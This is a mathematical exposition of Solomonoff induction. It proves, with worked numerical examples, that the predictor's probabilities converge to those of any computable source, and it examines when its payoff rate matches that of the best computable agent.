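# Solomonoff induction on computable data sources: proving and checking that its payoff rate matches the best computable agent's

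## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting a sequence of bits. It averages the predictions of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. No computer can carry out the full average, so the method serves as an ideal of prediction and a subject for theorems. The best-known theorem concerns how close its probabilities come to the true ones. A further question is how well an agent would do by acting on the method's probabilities.

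A commenter on the LessWrong post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* answered that question. The commenter claimed that when the data come from a computable probability distribution, such as a fair coin, the predictor's payoff rate will quickly "converge to or above the expected payoff rate of the best computable stochastic agent". (A stochastic agent can make random choices.) The commenter gave no proof, and was replying to someone who suspected that the predictor would keep accepting a coin bet at slightly bad odds forever. The claim is nearly a theorem, but making it one requires defining a computable distribution, specifying what the predictor does, explaining how something that only outputs probabilities can earn a payoff, and defining what it means for one rate to converge to another.

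### Bits, sources and the fair coin

A predictor takes a finite string x of past bits, assigns a probability to each value of the next bit, receives that bit, and repeats. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a function from finite strings to probabilities for the next bit.

The bits come from a source, written μ, which is a probability distribution over infinite sequences. One can't define such a distribution by giving each infinite sequence its own probability, because under a fair coin every single infinite sequence has probability zero. The definition works through beginnings instead. Let μ(x) be the probability that the sequence starts with the string x. The empty string gets probability 1, and for every x the two ways of going on must share out what x has:

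μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x).

For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2⁻ⁿ for every string x of n bits, so 1101 and 1111 both have probability 1/16. For a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.75, 1101 has probability 0.75³ × 0.25, about 0.105, and 1111 has probability 0.75⁴, about 0.316. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x), which is always 1/2 for the fair coin.

Coin flips are the simplest case. A source may also repeat the previous bit with probability 0.9, change its behaviour on a schedule, or put all its probability on one sequence, such as the binary digits of π. The definition does not require the bits to be independent or their probabilities to stay constant.

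A source is computable when a single program can take any finite string and any desired precision and return the string's probability to that precision. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) uses the word "estimable" for this and keeps "recursive" for functions that a program can calculate exactly and then halt. The looser notion is useful because it includes sources such as a coin whose chance of 1 is 1/π. The decimal expansion of 1/π never ends, but a program can work out as many digits as anyone wants.

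The complexity k of a source is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities on a chosen universal machine. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs once it has a description of that machine. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ over all programs at or below 1, so the terms can be used as weights.

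The choice of universal machine can make a large difference to complexity. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translator program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the translator's length, but translators can be long. Sterkenburg notes that for a particular object, the gap between its complexities on two machines can be arbitrarily large. For example, a fair coin takes very few bits to describe on an ordinary machine, but someone could build a universal machine that needs a million. A claim about the limit holds regardless, because it only needs the complexity k to be finite, which it is on every universal machine. However, the number of rounds before the limit is a useful guide does depend on k.

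### Two constructions of the predictor

The first construction uses a machine with three tapes, of the kind that *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* describes for lay readers: one tape for input, one for working, one for output. In the version needed here the machine reads its input in one direction and can never take back a bit of output, and the technical name for it is a monotone machine. Take a universal machine of this type and fill its input tape with fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Written as a sum,

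M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁽ᵖ⁾, over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts only up to the last input bit the machine needed in order to finish x. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. The preference for short programs comes out of the coin flips; nobody has to add it by hand. To predict, one divides as before: M(1 | x) = M(x1)/M(x).

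The second construction is a weighted average, or mixture, of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, each of which assigns probabilities to strings. Each hypothesis has a positive weight of about 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and M(x) is the sum of each weight times the probability that hypothesis assigns to x. Dividing M(x1) by M(x) then means updating the weights by Bayes' rule and averaging the hypotheses' predictions with the new weights.

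A small example with three hypotheses shows how the predictor works. The fair coin starts with weight 1/2, the coin that lands 1 three times in four with 1/4, and "every bit is 1" with 1/4. The string 1101 rules out the third hypothesis, which gave it probability zero. The fair coin's weight becomes 1/2 × 0.0625 = 0.0313, and the biased coin's becomes 1/4 × 0.105 = 0.0264. Rescaled to sum to one, these weights are 54% and 46%, so the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.75, or about 0.61. The full predictor does the same calculation with infinitely many hypotheses.

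Textbooks long used the two constructions interchangeably because of a proof that they agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that, except for the value at the empty string, every predictor of the first form is also one of the second form, and vice versa. One direction has a short proof. Every program that produces output on the universal machine splits into a code for some machine T and the input that T then reads. A random tape begins with a given c-bit code with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and the output then follows the distribution that T produces from random input. Grouping the programs by their code turns the sum over programs into a sum over machines, each with weight 2⁻ᶜ.

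From the mixture form one can read off the property that the convergence proof needs. All the terms in the sum are positive, so dropping every term but the true source's leaves

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ μ(x) for every string x,

give or take a constant factor that depends on how one codes the list. This is dominance. For the fair coin it means that M never gives a string of n flips less than a fixed fraction of 2⁻ⁿ, no matter how long the string grows. Some authors start from here. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) defines M as any function in the relevant class that dominates all the others, which according to Wood and colleagues admits strictly more predictors than the two constructions do. The extra ones do no harm to the claim, because dominance is all that the proof of convergence uses.

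### Why a coin needs no "true program"

The LessWrong post introduced Solomonoff induction with a different guarantee. If a "true program" of some length N generates the data, the predictor will make only a limited number of mistakes and then none. Several commenters objected that a quantum random number generator, as far as anyone knows, has no such program. They were right about the generator, but as another commenter pointed out, Solomonoff induction assumes only that the probability of each bit, given the earlier bits, is computable.

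The machine construction does not bring the true program back in, even though every term in its sum is a definite program with a definite output. The fair coin shows why. The universal machine has a short code, c bits long, that makes it copy the rest of the input tape to the output. For the machine to print a particular run of n flips this way, the random tape must start with those c bits and continue with exactly those n outcomes, which has probability 2⁻ᶜ × 2⁻ⁿ. The first factor is the weight of the hypothesis, which is the c-bit code, and the second is the fair coin's probability for the run. The hypothesis stays c bits long however many flips there are, because the outcomes are in the random input. It also predicts correctly, since half of the tapes that begin with this code and match the run so far continue with a 0 and half with a 1.

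A biased coin takes only a little more code. The program "Read two input bits; print 0 if both are 0, otherwise print 1" prints a 1 three times in four. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out the general correspondence behind this for everything in the mixture. A monotone machine fed with coin flips defines a distribution of the required kind, and every distribution of that kind comes from some monotone machine.

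The sum also includes programs that list the outcomes, and one participant in the thread found the competition between the two sorts "inconvenient". A hypothesis that hard-codes the flips needs about one more bit for each flip, which halves its weight each time. The coin hypothesis keeps its weight, but each flip halves the probability it gives to the data, so the contributions of both hypotheses shrink at the same rate. However, the list also needs extra bits to mark where it ends, and more of them as it gets longer. On a typical run of flips, its contribution therefore starts smaller than the coin hypothesis's and shrinks faster.

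### Programs that stop printing

The mixture has one awkward feature. Some programs print x and then halt, and others print x and run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), and so

M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).

A function that satisfies this with "less than or equal to", and gives the empty string at most 1, is a semimeasure, which is a probability distribution that may be missing some probability. The hypotheses in the mixture are semimeasures too. M loses some probability at every string. Wood and colleagues proved a lower bound on this loss by considering programs of the form "run this other program until it has printed n bits, then stop". Such programs exist for every n, and the share of M(x) they account for shrinks only as fast as n becomes hard to describe.

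The standard fix, which Solomonoff proposed, is to rescale the predictions so that they sum to 1. Suppose that M(x) is 0.0100, M(x0) is 0.0045 and M(x1) is 0.0050. The raw predictions are 45% and 50%, with 5% missing. Normalisation divides each by their sum, 95%, and gives 47.4% and 52.6%. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state the rule for any finite alphabet and note that it preserves the ratios between predictions. They also note that the normalised M is never smaller than the raw M on any string, so dominance and the resulting guarantee of good prediction still hold.

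On a computable source, the choice between the raw M and the normalised version doesn't matter in the limit. It does matter for sequences that are only partly regular, such as one where every second bit copies the bit before it and the other bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the raw M can fail to learn even a simple rule of this kind, while the normalised version learns all such computable sub-patterns.

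One could also avoid the leak by excluding leaky hypotheses. But no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else. A program can easily list all the monotone machines, which lets it approximate M from below. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who only wants correct predictions on computable sources could use the mixture over computable distributions alone, which is already a proper distribution. He seems to be right as far as the claim about payoffs goes, since that mixture also dominates every computable source.

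### From probabilities to payoffs

A predictor outputs only probabilities. The person who made the claim pointed this out in the thread, rather sharply, when objecting to the proposal to offer the predictor a bet. To earn anything, the predictor needs a rule for choosing and a payoff rule, which sets what an agent gets in a round from its choice and the bit that follows.

The agent chooses the option with the highest expected payoff according to the stated probabilities. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, illustrates this rule with losses that measure discomfort. Taking an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while taking sunglasses has a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss when the probability of rain is above 1/8. An agent that acts on M's probabilities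 and an agent that acts on the true ones both follow this rule, so they choose differently only when their probabilities fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. Hutter's results assume that payoffs are bounded and that the agent's choice does not affect the bits that follow.

Three payoff rules cover most of what people have in mind: a score for stated probabilities, a count of correct guesses, and a bet. The first two come from the original claim, and the bet, with its odds, comes from the other side of the argument.

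| Payoff rule | The agent chooses | A round pays | Best expected payoff per round on a fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for a stated probability | a probability q that the next bit is 1 | 1 − (b − q)², where b is the bit | 0.75, by stating 1/2 |
| Forced guess | 0 or 1 | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.5, by guessing either |
| Bet that may be declined | accept or decline | accept: +1 on a 1, −1.000001 on a 0; decline: 0 | 0, by declining |

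The score in the table is strictly proper, which means that an agent maximises its expected score only by stating the true probability. For a fair coin, stating 0.6 gives an average score of 0.74, while stating 0.5 gives 0.75. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the observed bit, is also strictly proper. But it has no lower bound, because it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. It therefore falls outside Hutter's condition and needs a separate argument.

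Normalisation affects only the score. Rescaling both probabilities by the same factor multiplies every option's expected payoff by that factor, so the best guess and the bets worth accepting stay the same.

### The claim in exact form

Fix a computable source μ and a bounded payoff rule. The informed agent knows μ and in every round makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. Let Pₙ(μ) be its expected total payoff over the first n rounds and Pₙ(M) that of an agent that chooses in the same way with M's probabilities. The payoff rate is the total divided by n. The claim is that

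[Pₙ(μ) − Pₙ(M)] / n → 0 as n grows.

The quantity in brackets is the regret. It may grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hutter makes "quickly" precise by bounding the difference in average profit by a constant times 1/√n.

This differs from the forum's wording in two places. It replaces "the best computable stochastic agent" with the informed agent. No agent, randomising or not, has a higher expected payoff than the informed one, so this change can only make the claim harder to satisfy. It also omits "or above", because M can't beat the informed agent in expectation. M can still beat a weaker agent, or beat any agent through luck on a particular run.

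The other change is that the claim concerns the difference between the payoff rates. The best agent's own rate need not have a limit, although "converge to" suggests that it does. For example, a source can produce blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 bits and so on, alternating between fair coin flips and all 1s, starting with coin flips. A very short program calculates its probabilities. Under the forced guess, the informed agent earns 1/2 per round in the coin blocks and 1 per round in the others. Because each block is about as long as everything before it, the agent's average keeps moving between about 2/3 at the end of the coin blocks and about 5/6 at the end of the blocks of 1s. M's average has no limit either, but the difference between the two averages goes to zero. Hutter's 2005 notation allows for this. He writes that one quantity converges to another when their difference goes to zero, without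 implying that either has a limit.

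## Proving that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones

The claim about payoffs depends on a theorem that M's probability for the next bit approaches the source's own when the source is computable. Solomonoff proved the theorem in 1978, when his method was fourteen years old. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes his result as the first error estimate for the method.

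M assigns every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. M's total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, therefore has a fixed upper limit. Since the number of rounds is unlimited, the error in most rounds must be very small.

### Dominance

The proof starts from dominance, which holds because the true source's weighted probability is one of the positive terms that add up to M(x):

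M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ μ(x) for every string x.

The inequality is exact when each hypothesis has weight 2 to the power of minus its complexity, as in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. Other codings add a constant to k.

The earlier mixture is small enough to check by hand. It gives weight 1/2 to the fair coin, 1/4 to "always heads" and 1/4 to the coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. Suppose the true source is the fair coin and it produces heads, tails, tails, heads (HTTH).

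| Round | Predicted probability of heads | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome | Loss to the fair coin, in bits | Fair coin's weight afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6875 | H | 0.6875 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.75 | T | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.568 | T | 0.432 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.539 | H | 0.539 | −0.11 | 0.78 |

The first prediction is 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.75 = 0.6875. The first head raises the weights of the two hypotheses that make heads more likely than tails, so the prediction rises to 0.75. The tail in round 2 then eliminates "always heads". Multiplying the four probabilities in the fourth column gives the mixture's probability for the whole string, 0.0400. The string's probability under the fair coin is 0.0625, so by dominance the mixture's probability must be at least half of that, 0.03125. The mixture has lost log₂(0.0625/0.0400) =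 0.64 bits relative to the fair coin, which is within the 1-bit limit set by the fair coin's starting weight of 1/2.

The last column shows where the 1-bit limit comes from. Hutter writes a hypothesis's updated weight as its starting weight times the probability it gives the data, divided by the probability the mixture gives the data. For the fair coin this is 0.5 × 0.0625/0.0400 = 0.78. Dominance is equivalent to the rule that no updated weight can exceed 1. The loss in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the weight has grown, here log₂(0.78/0.5) = 0.64. A weight that starts at 1/2 can at most double, so the loss cannot exceed 1 bit. As the flips continue, the fair coin's weight tends to 1 with probability 1, and the loss tends to 1 bit.

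The proof doesn't require simple hypotheses to have larger weights. It works with any positive weight w for the true source, with 1/w in place of 2ᵏ. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to doubt that Solomonoff induction supports Occam's razor, because dominance makes the predictor reliable and he finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. The proof supports him as far as the limit is concerned, but the preference does affect the size of the bound. Weights that sum to at most 1 can't be large for every source, and M's are large for the simple ones, so the bound is smaller for them.

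### A limit on the relative entropy

Dividing the dominance inequality by M(x) and taking logarithms gives

ln [μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ k ln 2 for every string x.

A bound that holds for every string also holds for an average over strings. Take all strings of n bits and average the left-hand side, counting each string in proportion to its true probability. The result is the relative entropy over n bits:

Dₙ = Σ μ(x) ln [μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ k ln 2.

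The bound is in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A source with a complexity of 10 bits therefore has Dₙ ≤ 6.93 nats. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds n.

A predictor with a permanent error can't satisfy such a limit. If a predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.6 but the coin is fair, its total relative entropy grows by about 0.0204 nats per round and passes 6.93 nats after 340 rounds.

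### Splitting the total between rounds

By the chain rule, the probability of a string under either μ or M is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per round. The "loss" column of the table lists the four terms for HTTH, which add up to 0.64 bits.

Two of those entries are negative, because in rounds 1 and 4 the mixture gave the outcome a higher probability than the fair coin did. On a particular run, then, gains in some rounds can offset losses in others. The averages behave better. Suppose that the bits so far are x and average the next round's term over the two possible outcomes, using their true probabilities:

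d(x) = μ(1 | x) ln [μ(1 | x)/M(1 | x)] + μ(0 | x) ln [μ(0 | x)/M(0 | x)].

This is the relative entropy for a single round. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Let dₜ be its value in round t and let E stand for the average over the source's possible runs. Then

Dₙ = E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ].

Hutter derives this line by line in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. The term for round t depends only on the first t bits, so averaging over the later bits leaves it unchanged. We can therefore average each term separately, first over the bit in round t and then over the bits before it.

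The formula holds for two rounds of the small mixture. In round 1 the true probability is 0.5 and the predicted one is 0.6875, so d₁ = 0.0758. In round 2 the prediction is 0.75 after a head and 0.55 after a tail, with relative entropies of 0.1438 and 0.0050. Their average is 0.0744, so the total for both rounds is 0.1502. To calculate the total directly, note that the mixture assigns HH, HT, TH and TT probabilities of 0.516, 0.172, 0.172 and 0.141. Averaging ln(0.25/0.516) and the three corresponding logarithms also gives 0.1502.

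No E[dₜ] is negative, so a good round can't cancel the expected loss of a bad one. The sum of the E[dₜ] is at most k ln 2, however many rounds there are.

### From relative entropy to squared error

Relative entropy is an awkward measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. The last step replaces it with the squared difference between the two probabilities. Let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the predicted one. Then

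2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − z)].

The right-hand side is the relative entropy for one round. Hutter omits the proof as elementary and refers to the textbook by Li and Vitányi, but it takes only a few lines. Fix y, and let f(z) be the right-hand side minus the left. At z = y both sides are zero, so f(y) = 0. The derivative is

f′(z) = (z − y) [1/(z(1 − z)) − 4].

The product z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, so the square bracket is never negative. Therefore f falls as z rises towards y and rises once z passes y, so its minimum is zero, at z = y. In the first round of the small mixture, the left-hand side is 2 × 0.1875² = 0.0703 and the right-hand side is 0.0758.

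Write eₜ for the difference between M's probability of a 1 in round t and the true probability. Then 2E[eₜ²] ≤ E[dₜ] in every round. Adding up the rounds and using the limit on the total gives the theorem:

E[e₁²] + E[e₂²] + E[e₃²] + … ≤ (k ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347k.

In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003), Solomonoff restated his 1978 result in this form, with the logarithm of M's dominance constant in place of k ln 2. Hutter's papers have k ln 2 without the division by two, only because Hutter adds the squared errors for both symbols, which are equal in a binary round.

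The inequality assumes that the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to 1, which is true of the normalised M. The raw M gives 0 a probability smaller than 1 − z, which increases the relative entropy on the right, so the bound still holds. Solomonoff credits Peter Gács with the proof for the raw M and adds that the normalised M can have a much smaller total error.

The inequality is nearly tight when the true probability is near 1/2. With a fair coin and a prediction of 0.6, the two sides are 0.0200 and 0.0204. It is much looser when the next bit is certain. If the next bit is certain to be 1 and the prediction is 0.9, the sides are 0.02 and 0.105. For a source that puts all its probability on one sequence, using the relative entropy directly gives a better bound. Each round in which M gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least ln 2 nats to the total relative entropy.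 That total is at most k ln 2, so there can be at most k such rounds.

### The bound for a fair coin

If the fair coin has a complexity of k = 10, for example, the expected squared errors over all rounds sum to at most 3.47.

This limits how often M can be badly wrong. A round with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 3.47/0.01, or 347. For errors above 0.01, each round adds more than 0.0001, so the limit is about 34,700. In general, making the error threshold ten times smaller makes the limit a hundred times larger.

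These limits apply to the average over runs, so a single run may have more large errors. Hutter shows that the number of large errors in a single run exceeds the limit on the average, divided by δ, with probability less than δ. With δ = 0.05, fewer than one run in twenty has more than about 6,930 rounds with an error above 0.1.

The limits also grow in proportion to k. On the machine for which the fair coin needs a million bits, the theorem guarantees only that the expected number of rounds with an error above 0.1 is at most 34.7 million.

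### What follows from a finite sum

The errors tend to zero with probability 1. By the theorem, the sum of the squared errors over all the rounds of a run has an expected value of at most 3.47. If the sum were infinite with positive probability, its expected value would be infinite, so the sum is finite with probability 1. Whenever it is finite, the squared errors must tend to zero, and so must the errors.

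The argument needs the sum of the expected squared errors to be finite, not just the expected squared error to tend to zero. Suppose a predictor makes an error of 1 in round t with probability 1/t, independently of the other rounds. Its expected squared error tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and with probability 1 it makes infinitely many errors. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite and, with probability 1, the errors eventually stop. Hutter's proof for larger alphabets infers convergence with probability 1 directly from vanishing expected errors. The conclusion still holds because his sum is finite. The distinction appears in a footnote in his paper on optimality.

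Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that Solomonoff's result isn't strong enough to prove convergence with probability 1. This is wrong for the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, as the argument just given shows. They may have meant the ratio of the two probabilities, which their next theorem covers and which does need a further argument.

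A result that holds with probability 1 can still fail on some sequences. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) proposes a different predictor to keep the sum of squared errors finite on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning one that passes every computable test of randomness.

#### When the large errors happen

The theorem limits the number of large errors but does not bound when the last one occurs. Restarting the proof at any point with the updated weights shows that the expected squared errors still to come sum to at most half the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true source's current weight. In the small mixture, this limit starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.12 after HTTH, when the fair coin's weight is 0.78.

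But a fair coin also produces HHHH one time in sixteen. The fair coin's weight then falls to 0.09, the predicted probability of heads is 0.90, and the limit on future squared errors rises to 1.22. At any later round, there is still a positive probability that every flip so far was heads, in which case the error is at least 0.4. Long runs of heads become so improbable that the expected total of squared errors stays finite, but there is no round after which the error is certain to be small.

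Large errors can also return because the source changes its behaviour. Solomonoff imagines a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are very small, and then receives questions about linguistics. He describes this as a sudden increase in k. It seems clearer to say that k never changes, because the complexity of the whole source includes the algebra, the linguistics and the time of the switch, and the limit covers the errors in both periods from the start. Another example is a binary source that prints a million 0s and then flips a fair coin. By the end of the 0s, M gives another 0 a probability close to 1, so its error when the coin starts is close to 0.5.

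#### How fast each error falls

A finite sum doesn't guarantee that the individual errors shrink faster than 1/n, though Solomonoff concluded from it that the errors in the individual bits "must decrease more rapidly than 1/n", and Vitányi and Li repeat this for the expected squared errors. For example, a series can have the term 1/j² at round 2ʲ, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at every other round. It adds up to about 1.64, but its term at round 1,024 is 0.01, about ten times 1/1,024.

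M breaks the supposed rule even on a source that prints only 0s, where its squared error exceeds 1/n infinitely often. The mixture contains the hypothesis "print 2ʲ zeros, then only 1s" for every j. A self-delimiting program can specify j in about 2 log₂ j bits, so this hypothesis has weight at least c/j² for some constant c > 0. After 2ʲ zeros, M's probability that the next bit is a 1 is at least this weight, although the true probability is zero. The squared error is then at least c²/j⁴, while 1/n is about 1/2ʲ, which is far smaller for large j. The exceptions come just after round numbers of bits, such as 2ʲ, where a short program could change its output.

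The theorem does imply a weaker statement, that for any positive c the expected squared errors can't stay above c/n from some round onwards, because the sum of 1/n is infinite. Solomonoff's conclusion would be correct if the expected squared errors never rose. The theorem also applies only to squared errors. Errors of size 1/n have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum.

### Larger alphabets

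Solomonoff proved his theorem for binary sequences, and Hutter extended it in 2001 to sequences over any finite alphabet. Hutter points out that the extension doesn't follow simply from encoding each symbol as a block of bits, because the predictor would have to predict a whole block before seeing any of it, while the binary theorem lets it see each bit before predicting the next.

Hutter's proof reduces many symbols to two in another way. In each round, it puts the symbols whose probabilities M overestimates into one group and those whose probabilities M underestimates into the other. Merging each group into a single symbol cannot raise the relative entropy. Let e be the amount by which M overestimates the total probability of the first group. Since the probabilities sum to 1, M underestimates that of the other group by the same amount. All the errors within a group have the same sign, so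 their squares add up to at most e². The total for both groups is then at most 2e², which by the binary inequality is no larger than the relative entropy. Summed over all symbols and rounds, the expected squared errors are therefore at most k ln 2, whatever the size of the alphabet.

### Convergence of the ratio

A small difference between two probabilities can hide a large ratio. If the true probability of a 1 is one in a million and the predicted probability is one in a thousand, the difference is less than 0.001, but the prediction is a thousand times too high. A separate theorem covers the ratio. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proved it with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

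h = (√μ(0 | x) − √M(0 | x))² + (√μ(1 | x) − √M(1 | x))².

This distance, h, is also never larger than the relative entropy for the round. This follows from the inequality −ln u ≥ 1 − u, which holds for every positive u, by setting u to the square root of the ratio of M's probability to the true one and averaging over the two outcomes.

Let r be the ratio of M's probability to the true probability for the bit that actually comes next. The average of (√r − 1)² over the possible next bits weights each bit by its true probability, which cancels the denominator of r, so the average is at most h. The expected values of (√r − 1)² over all rounds therefore sum to at most k ln 2. By the same reasoning as before, r tends to 1 with probability 1. For the fair coin with k = 10, the expected number of rounds in which √r differs from 1 by more than 0.1 is at most 693.

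The theorem covers only bits that occur, and an example of Hutter's shows that this restriction is necessary. Suppose the true source prints a 1 in round t with probability 1/(2t³), and the only other hypothesis gives it probability 1/(2t²). The true source has about a 45% chance of never printing a 1. On that all-zero run, the mixture's probability of a 1 exceeds the true probability by a factor that grows in proportion to t. The difference between the two probabilities still tends to zero, because the probability of a 1 tends to zero under both hypotheses, and the ratio for the 0s that do occur tends to 1.

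This example also shows that the predictor can predict well without identifying the source. The other hypothesis has about a 36% chance of producing the same run of 0s. If the two start with equal weights, the true source's weight settles near 56%. An informal account of convergence in which the true source's weight goes to 1 would fail here, but the proof through relative entropy covers this case unchanged.

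### Proofs that give no rate

Gács had already proved in another way that the ratio converges, and Vitányi and Li present a version of his argument. Given the bits of the string x so far, the expected value of the fraction M(x)/μ(x) after the next bit is never higher than its present value. Joseph Doob proved that such a process, a kind of martingale, converges to a finite limit with probability 1 as x grows. By dominance the fraction never falls below 2⁻ᵏ, so the limit isn't zero. The ratio r, which is each new value of the fraction divided by the previous one, must therefore tend to 1. The argument also works for blocks of any fixed length, such as the next hundred bits.

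Doob's theorem doesn't show how long the fraction takes to settle, so the proof gives no count of large errors. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* presents a proof without martingales as an improvement, partly because it shows that the convergence is rapid. According to *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, a single bound on the expected sum of Hellinger distances is enough to derive both Solomonoff's theorem and Gács's.

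Sterkenburg takes a third route, using a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It requires only that every event with positive probability under the source also has positive probability under the predictor, which dominance ensures. The predictor's probabilities then converge to the source's with probability 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states the result as "M merges strongly with every computable measure". Strong merging goes further than the results above because the probabilities converge for all future events at once, including events that depend on infinitely many bits, such as whether the proportion of heads tends to 1/2. But the theorem's condition doesn't depend on the size of the source's weight. A source with a weight of 1/2 and one with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000) both satisfy it, so the theorem can't be used to work out how many rounds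 the predictor needs for either source.

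## Comparing payoffs with those of the best computable agent

M's probabilities approach the true ones on every computable source. To derive a result about payoffs from this, we need to know how much the best computable agent can expect to earn, and how much an agent loses by acting on M's probabilities when they differ slightly from the true ones.

### What the best computable agent earns

The agent's choices don't affect the bits, so nothing it does in one round changes what it can earn in another. Its expected total payoff is the sum of its expected payoffs in each round, so it maximises the total by maximising its expected payoff in each round. The informed agent does this, so no agent of any kind has a higher expected total.

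An agent can't raise its best expected payoff by choosing among its options at random. The expected payoff of a random choice is the average of the options' expected payoffs, weighted by how often the agent picks each, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Always guessing heads has an expected payoff of 0.7 per round, while guessing heads at random 70% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The argument assumes only that the agent's random choices carry no information about the next bit beyond what the past bits provide.

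*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the same fact about predictors. A computable source is its own best predictor, so an upper bound on M's average regret against the source also bounds its average regret against every other predictor, including uncomputable ones.

The 0.7 coin also shows that an agent's payoff depends on how it uses M. Suppose the agent guesses heads with a probability equal to M's probability of heads. As M's probability approaches 0.7, the agent's payoff rate approaches 0.58, while a one-line program that always guesses heads gets 0.7. The claim about payoffs therefore holds for an agent that always takes the best option according to M, but not for one that samples its guesses from M. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* makes this distinction and finds that the deterministic version is as good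 as any other scheme, probabilistic or deterministic, apart from corrections that grow like a square root.

However, the claim is about the best *computable* agent, and the informed agent may be uncomputable even when its source is computable. To make a forced guess, the informed agent must determine whether the probability of a 1 is above or below 1/2. A program that calculates this probability more and more precisely might get 0.5000, then 0.50000000, and never determine whether a later digit differs from zero. If the probability is exactly 1/2, either guess is equally good, but the program can't confirm that it is. If the program stops calculating and guesses, the true probability may be slightly on the other side of 1/2.

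One can build a computable source that catches every program in this way. Number all the programs. In round t, the source runs program t on the number t. If the program halts after s steps and outputs 1, the source prints a 1 with probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾. If it halts after s steps with any other output, the probability is 1/2 − 2⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾, and if it never halts, the probability is exactly 1/2. This source is computable, because running the programs for more steps gives its probabilities more precisely. Now take any computable agent, and write a program that takes a number t, works out what the agent would guess in round t if every earlier bit were 0, and outputs the opposite. This program has some number e. If the first e − 1 bits are all 0, then in round e the source favours the bit that the agent doesn't guess. (For an agent that randomises, the program can estimate which guess is more likely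 and output the opposite of that.)

The mistake is a cheap one. It costs 2⁻ˢ of a correct guess, where s is at least the time that the program needs to imitate the agent. More generally, a computable agent can come as close to the informed agent as anyone likes. In round t, let it calculate the probability of the next bit to within 2⁻ᵗ and take the option that is best according to the result. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an error of e in the probability changes the expected payoff of any option by at most e, so the option it takes is worse than the best one by at most 2e. Over all rounds the agent therefore loses at most

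2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

points, and its payoff rate after n rounds is within 2/n of the informed agent's. Ten extra bits of precision in every round reduce the total loss to about 0.002 points.

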